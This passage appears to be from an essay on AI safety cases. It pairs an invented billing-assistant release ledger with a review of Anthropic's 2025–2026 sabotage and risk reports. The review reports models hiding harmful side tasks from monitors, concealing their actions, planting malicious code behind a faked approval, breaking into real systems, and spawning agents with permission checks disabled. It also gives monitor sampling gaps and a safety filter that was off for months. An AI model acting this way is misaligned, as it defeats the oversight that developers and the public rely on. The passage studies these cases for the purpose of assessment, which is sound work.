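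The formula gives 0.95 when the harm is nineteen times as bad as the interruption. A level this high makes sense for the full release of a new version, because waiting does little harm while the old version can handle the other 90% of conversations. The limit on failures needs a similar justification.

### The ledger

In this example the assistant serves only household customers, who keep asking the same mix of questions. Experts grade live conversations only during a limited release.

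| Month | Event | Claim | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 clean tests | Version 1 meets the limit | 0.984 | Full release |
| 3 | 2% of conversations are in Polish | Version 1 meets the limit in English | 0.984 | Staff take the Polish conversations |
| 6 | The supplier offers version 2 | Version 2 meets the limit in English | 0.935 | Limited release |
| 7 | 310 clean graded conversations | The same | 0.95 | Full release |
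| 9 | One serious failure | The same | 0.66 | Roll back to version 1 |
| 12 | A repair, and 1,800 more clean graded conversations | Repaired version 2 meets the limit in English | 0.91 | Limited release |

In month 3, the company has no tests in Polish, so its tests can't rule out an overall failure rate of 2%. The top claim has always been limited to English, but nothing has stopped the assistant from answering in other languages. The company adds a language check that sends conversations in other languages to staff, and narrows sub-claim 1 to English. Confidence in the narrower claim is still 0.984 because every test was in English.

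In month 6, the team compares the two versions' answers to the old test questions and is 90% sure that the old evidence applies to version 2. If it doesn't, the team would be 50% sure that version 2 meets the limit. Its overall confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.984 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.935.

Version 2 handles about 100 conversations a week, and after three weeks the experts have graded 310 without finding a serious failure. A version that only just breaks the limit would have a 73% chance of getting through these 310 conversations without a serious failure, but a version that fails in 1 in 40 conversations would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance. The limited release therefore does protect against the more serious mistake.

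In month 9, a customer complains that the assistant said a disputed charge had been cancelled when it hadn't, and staff confirm the mistake. In the two-point calculation, one serious failure divides the odds by ten, so the odds that version 2 meets the limit fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, and confidence falls to about 0.66.

The company can roll back only because the supplier still offers version 1. Both versions use the same policy documents and could make the same mistake, so before rolling back, staff test version 1 with the customer's question, and it answers correctly. They must also check that version 1's other dependencies haven't changed since it last handled most of the traffic.

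Engineers then add a filter that hands a conversation to staff whenever version 2 is about to say that it has cancelled a charge. The filter can't change any other answer, so version 2's earlier conversations remain relevant. By month 12, experts have graded a random sample of 1,800 of them and found no other serious failure. The company keeps the known failure in the record, and confidence reaches 0.91. A full release would require about 760 more clean conversations.

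### What the figures assume

Each figure depends on an assumption that another assessor might reject:

| Month | Assumption | Less favourable assumption | Confidence | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assessor is 80% sure before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 50% sure | 0.984 → 0.937 | Limited release |
| 3 | The language check catches every Polish conversation | It misses 1 in 200, and the assistant fails in all of those | 0.984 → 0.978 | No change |
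| 6 | The team is 90% sure that the old evidence applies | 70% sure | 0.935 → 0.84 | No live trial of version 2 |
| 9 | A good version fails once in 10,000 conversations | It might fail as rarely as once in 100,000, so a failure counts more heavily against it | 0.66 → 0.17 | No change |

The month 6 assumption is the hardest to defend. To reach 0.90, the team has to be about 83% sure that the old evidence applies, but nine harmless updates out of ten would support only 61%. The calculation is also more generous than the conservative methods for carrying evidence over, which would cap version 2's starting confidence at 0.90.

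The month 9 figure has a different problem. It includes the failure but none of the roughly 8,000 other conversations that version 2 handled after its full release. Even a version that averages only one serious failure per 10,000 conversations has a 55% chance of at least one in 8,000. If customers reported every failure and the company counted this way, it would withdraw most such versions within two months.

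The company can't count the 8,000 conversations as successes either, because customers may not report every failure. If they report one serious failure in five, confidence after the complaint is 0.89, still just below the level for withdrawal. If they report every failure, confidence is above 0.999. So the decision depends on a reporting rate that the company has never measured.

It could have avoided this problem by continuing to grade a random sample after the full release. With 2,000 clean graded conversations over the two months, confidence would have been 0.991 before the complaint and 0.92 after it. Version 2 could then have stayed in limited release.

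### When the list of doubts points to a different decision

The company also updates its list of doubts after each event. Doubt 11, about unknown attack techniques, and doubt 16, about customers in debt, remain open all year. The board accepted both before release.

| Month | Confidence | Other open doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.984 | None |
| 3 | 0.984 | Staff may fail to take over conversations in Polish |
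| 6 | 0.935 | Hired testers have attacked only version 1; graders may miss version 2's mistakes |
| 7 | 0.95 | The same two |
| 9, after the rollback | 0.984 in version 1 | None |
| 12 | 0.91 in repaired version 2 | None |

In month 3, confidence doesn't change, but doubt 15 reopens because every hand-over in the staff trial was in English. A Polish customer who waits a week for a reply doesn't count as one of the assistant's failures, so the calculation can't reflect this problem. The company answers the doubt by putting Polish speakers on each shift.

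In month 7, confidence was high enough for a full release, but both doubts about version 2 were still unresolved. The 310 clean conversations resolved neither, because they involved ordinary customers and the same graders. The company should have kept version 2 in limited release until it had resolved both.

In month 12 the list of doubts looks better than the confidence figure. The company has since repeated the attacks on version 2 and tested its graders with planted mistakes, so only the two accepted doubts are open, as at the first release. Confidence is lower than it was then because the calculation leaves out any effect of the filter. That is cautious, but the filter may miss a false promise that uses unexpected words, so the company should wait for more evidence.

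In both cases, a full release requires confidence of at least 0.95, and the board must have examined and accepted any doubt that remains open.

### Waiting without delaying urgent action

A company that reacts to every reading may keep restricting and restoring a service that hasn't changed. Engineers call this flapping. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a week with a steady underlying dispute rate of 9%, and the company sends all disputes to staff whenever the weekly rate exceeds 10%. Chance alone would push the weekly rate above 10% in about one week in eight.

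To prevent this, Herd and Heinemann suggest a "minimum evidence window", which means acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations. If the billing company acted only after disputes stayed above 10% for two weeks in a row, it would raise a false alarm less than once a year. If disputes really jumped to 25%, the extra week would lead to about one serious failure. The company could avoid that delay by acting at once when disputes exceed 15%, which would almost never happen by chance if the true rate were 9%.

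A waiting rule shouldn't apply to a confirmed serious failure or a leak. Waiting for a second leak would mean letting another customer be harmed to be sure about the first. The first week above 10% should still prompt a review the same day, even though the restriction doesn't take effect yet.

The company should be slower to lift a restriction than to impose one. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules for repeated decisions, because each new check is another chance to pass by luck. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,995 conversations in a single attempt. If the company restarts the test from zero after each unsuccessful attempt, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts rises to 40%. The company should therefore fix the number of conversations before the next review and keep every earlier failure in the record.

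### Who may overrule the rules

Anyone on duty should be able to restrict the assistant without asking permission, because a mistaken restriction wastes only some staff time. Keeping a version running while confidence in it is below the required level should need the agreement of the safety lead and someone outside the product team. They should write down their reason and set an expiry date, perhaps a week later, because a temporary exception can otherwise become routine.

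In month 9, a product manager might object that one failure in 8,000 conversations is well within the limit. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on what share of failures customers report. Version 1 is available, so the safety lead can roll back first and then have experts grade a sample of the 8,000. If the company had no earlier version and staff couldn't handle the extra work, the case for an exception would be stronger.

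Herd and Heinemann recommend recording every decision for audit and expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries to a live feed. The record should include each time managers overruled the rules. If they overrule five restrictions out of six, either the levels are wrong or the managers are ignoring them.

### Changes agreed in advance

The company can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance which changes it will allow and what tests each must pass. American regulation of medical devices has a formal version of this, called the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law from December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further application.

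FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for changing a device that uses AI into three parts. The first lists a limited number of specific changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan risks having its devices seized. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the version issued in August 2025, which also covers when a change still needs a new application.

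One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer, and the share of real emergencies it detects must stay within a set margin of the original's. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. In another scenario, the retrained software also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan included no tests of it.

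Two of the recommendations would help the billing company. The first is to test each new version against both the original and the most recent version, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed. Under the second, if a change fails its tests because of a problem with the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. A manager therefore can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result, and the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need its review.

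The recommendations are weaker on withdrawing an update. Rollback appears only in an appendix, as a question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for it, "if applicable". The billing company should make rollback a fixed part of its own plan:

> A new model from the supplier may handle 10% of conversations after the team has compared its answers with version 1's and testers have attacked it for two weeks. It may handle the rest after 500 graded conversations without a serious failure, if confidence is at least 0.95 and the board has accepted every open doubt. If a confirmed serious failure takes confidence below 0.90, the person on duty restores the previous version within an hour.

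Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026) reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans.

These plans are hardest to write for devices built on generative AI, such as language models. As Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains, such a device may accept open-ended requests and can change in many of the same ways as the billing assistant. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on regulating these devices, including monitoring them after release. The billing company can't list its supplier's changes in advance either, so its plan specifies the tests that any new model must pass.

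## How Anthropic's risk assessments changed in 2025 and 2026

The billing company example is invented, but Anthropic has publicly revised a real safety argument. Between October 2025 and August 2026, it repeatedly assessed how likely its models were to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, which are actions that conflict with their developers' intentions. Nobody can estimate that risk by sampling conversations and counting catastrophes, so Anthropic rates it in words. It rated the risk "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low".

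### The pilot report and its conditions

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. Company policy would require an argument of this kind once a model passed a capability threshold that, they reported, no model had yet reached. They called it a "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, without arguing that it fell below a set level. The report was mainly about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began.

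Anthropic mainly argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. It cited monitoring, security and the model's similarity to earlier ones as further support.

The evidence for the second claim shows that such support can quickly become outdated. In one test, a model had to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts when its reasoning was hidden from the monitor. It never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task despite instructions not to. The claim therefore depended partly on a weakness that a later model might not have, and Anthropic expected models in the near future to be able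 to subvert many of its assessments.

Anthropic listed 13 claims that the argument depended on, each with an example of what would undermine it unless further investigation resolved the doubt. These are five of them:

| Claim | Example of what would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit, a set of tests for dangerous goals and behaviour | Staff start using a newly fine-tuned model widely without one |
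| The audit methods can find dangerous tendencies | A model that has had an audit attempts an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action that could substantially raise a listed risk |
| The model has no new abilities that weaken the audit | Its reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
| Many people can see how the model behaves | Fewer than 25 technical staff can do so in a risky setting |
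| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as the last one covered |

This is a dependency list like the billing company's, and its numbers make some conditions easy to check. Checking the others takes judgement, because two assessors could disagree about what counts as three months of progress.

Anthropic then applied the conditions to its newer models. Opus 4.1 met them after a lighter audit found no major new concerns. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't, because both were better at recognising tests and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report, so the argument didn't cover its newest models when the report came out. The main evidence dated from 20 August, ten weeks before publication.

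METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an internal Anthropic team each reviewed the pilot using evidence the public didn't see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also considered the claim that the assessment would apply to later models within its stated scope. According to Bowman and colleagues, both reviews accepted the rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern. It said more discussion might have settled some of the disagreements, but it published without waiting for a consensus. Work on the pilot also led Anthropic to change its training methods to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

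### Opus 4.6 and the first company-wide report

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 made a new argument. The pilot report had started with its model's unreliability on complex tasks. The new report started with what Anthropic expected from its experience with earlier models and its training methods, then turned to the results of an alignment assessment. Unreliability now appeared only as part of a third claim, that the model couldn't undermine that assessment. Anthropic seems to have been relying less on what its models couldn't do and more on what it knew about how they behaved, which makes the quality of the tests more important.

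METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several sub-claims were weak and needed more analysis and experiments. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

Those weeks are good evidence that Opus 4.6 did not often misbehave openly and was not far more capable than the tests suggested, because somebody would probably have noticed. But they would have looked the same if the model had misbehaved only when it had a rare opportunity inside Anthropic, and most of the pilot's routes to catastrophe involved use inside the company.

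The record was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a security test. Anthropic didn't find the incident until August, so neither Anthropic nor METR could have considered it in February. The incident doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use.

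Also in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaced the assessment of a single model with one of the whole company, which Anthropic planned to repeat every three to six months. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a company much more promising for addressing misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. This makes sense if much of the danger comes from internal use, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

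METR's next review covered a different danger, that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. By May, most of the tests of independent work were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for further improvement to show. The argument therefore relied on a survey of 16 staff (METR, 2026). This sample is so small that even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff might have disagreed, at 95% classical confidence. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public report.

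### Mythos Preview

Anthropic updated its assessment in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. This time, both the model and what Anthropic knew about its behaviour had changed. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively hidden what they were doing.

These findings made it harder to argue, as the pilot had about Opus 4, that the model couldn't cover its tracks. Anthropic instead judged that the model had misbehaved in order to finish its work, and didn't think this implied a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions. It also cited its alignment assessments, internal monitoring and security, and said it hoped to extend the monitoring. The document's changelog has an entry for 10 April.

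Anthropic now rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The comparison was more informative than the rating, because "very low" alone would have suggested that nothing had changed.

### Why the August rating rose

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It divided the misalignment argument into eight numbered claims. The first was that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without detection. That claim is more cautious than the pilot's statement that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide evidence of its actions.

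In a later system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". So the company had become less sure that its argument would reveal a problem, but it hadn't concluded that a particular claim was false.

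The best-documented of these incidents took place at the UK's AI Security Institute between 25 and 28 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis, the Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs the model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

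Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's general releases. The runs are therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour, but better evidence of what the model will do when nothing stops it.

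The pilot had described almost this situation as a reason to doubt the audit methods. Arguably, the attack didn't raise any of the listed risks enough to meet the condition. If it did meet the condition, the doubt applies to every model whose rating relies on the same methods, and another audit of the same kind can't resolve that doubt.

Anthropic raised the rating before reading the transcripts and published its assessment of them ten weeks later, on 23 October. It was right to act first and investigate afterwards, as the billing company was when it rolled back version 2.

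### What the monitoring could have caught

On 30 July, Anthropic had also disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set containing the January incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

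The wider search is reassuring, but less than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents, but a search that misses half of such incidents could have done the same. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually similar, which would make a search that found one likely to find the others.

One of Anthropic's August arguments was that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect this when Anthropic had missed real break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

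The strength of the argument depends on where the model acts. The security blog reports that one monitor sampled 25% of the impactful actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If the sampling is random, the monitor has an even chance of sampling at least one harmful action after about three attempts in the first case and about 350 in the second. It must then also recognise the action as harmful.

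Some activity wasn't monitored at all. One employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many of other people's jobs, which is how staff discovered the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

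After the incidents, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These measures can raise confidence in future monitoring, but not confidence about what happened in the months when some agents went unrecorded.

### A control that had been off for eleven months

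The August report also corrected an earlier rating. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so the problem didn't appear in the records.

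Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, which is the right remedy for a broken filter. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

The company then changed its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", because its argument at the time had overlooked the contractor platforms. Revising the earlier rating was right, since the doubt had applied all along. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. Finding that one control had been off for eleven months suggests that the company may be slow to notice other such failures.

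### Saturated tests and changed thresholds

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with weaker support. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements, even though Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company relied instead on its estimate that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That estimate relates more directly to the concern than a test score does, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

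Anthropic had meanwhile changed two of the thresholds it uses to judge its models. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons changed from whether AI could "significantly help" people trying to make them to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant help but says they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but it means that both the claim and the evidence changed between the February and August reports.

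### What METR's later reviews could establish

METR's most critical review was of the August misalignment argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

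That last doubt matters more than the agreement because it leaves the models' limited ability as the main support for the rating, and that support weakens with each new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It removed nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

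METR had much more access for a second review, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR discloses in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR lists what it couldn't discuss, but readers have to take its word for what the redacted evidence shows.

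Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report. The model described the misalignment section as candid, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that the company had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not expand the report in response. A model's review of an argument about its own safety can raise useful objections, but its approval shouldn't count for much.

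### How often developers reassess

The August report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. A month's delay is short for a 186-page report, but it matters when models change this quickly. The incidents behind the new rating came to light after 15 July, so Anthropic had to use later evidence to judge the models it had in July. Because reports can be up to six months apart, Anthropic might not publish a full assessment of a change on 16 July until the following February. System cards for new models can fill some of the gap, and one did repeat the new misalignment rating.

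OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied reassessment to different triggers. OpenAI proposes safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. This could catch a dangerous new ability early, but a change in who uses a finished model wouldn't trigger it. Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro relied instead on testing models at regular intervals. A developer needs both kinds of trigger, as in the EU's Code, which combines events with a six-month update.

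### What a verbal rating can show

When Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" and gave its reason, the public learned that it had become more worried and why, but not by how much. In the pilot, Anthropic said that it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability, which is a fair reason to avoid one. But verbal ratings also have cutoffs, so they can miss a large change in risk and register a small one. If "very low" meant a risk below 1 in 1,000, a ninefold rise from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 would leave the rating unchanged, while a further rise to 11 in 10,000 would change it.

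A one-word risk rating also combines the risk if an argument is right with doubt about whether it is right. Suppose an assessor thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 2 in 10,000. With a 10% chance, it is about 11 in 10,000. Anthropic could therefore reasonably raise its rating because it had become less confident in its argument, even if it believed the argument still supported the old rating.

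Risk ratings expressed in words are harder to combine than numbers. Anthropic's eighth claim was that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz points out that this alone makes the total risk at least "low", however small the other risks are. If so, the argument never supported a total of "very low", whatever happened in the cybersecurity tests. Somebody would probably have noticed the problem if they had been adding up numbers.

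Readers can also mistake the correction of a small error for a change in the assessment. Until 25 June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card rated alignment risk as "low", while the main text rated it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low", and seven weeks later it raised the rating to "low". Someone who read only the summaries would have seen the rating fall and then rise, although only the second change reflected new evidence.

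Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify. The eight numbered claims are a step in that direction. Anthropic could improve on the overall rating by keeping the same claims across reports and recording whether support for each had grown or shrunk, which evidence caused the change, and whether the wording had changed. Readers could then see, for example, whether the July incidents had weakened the claim about covert capabilities, the claims about monitoring, or both.
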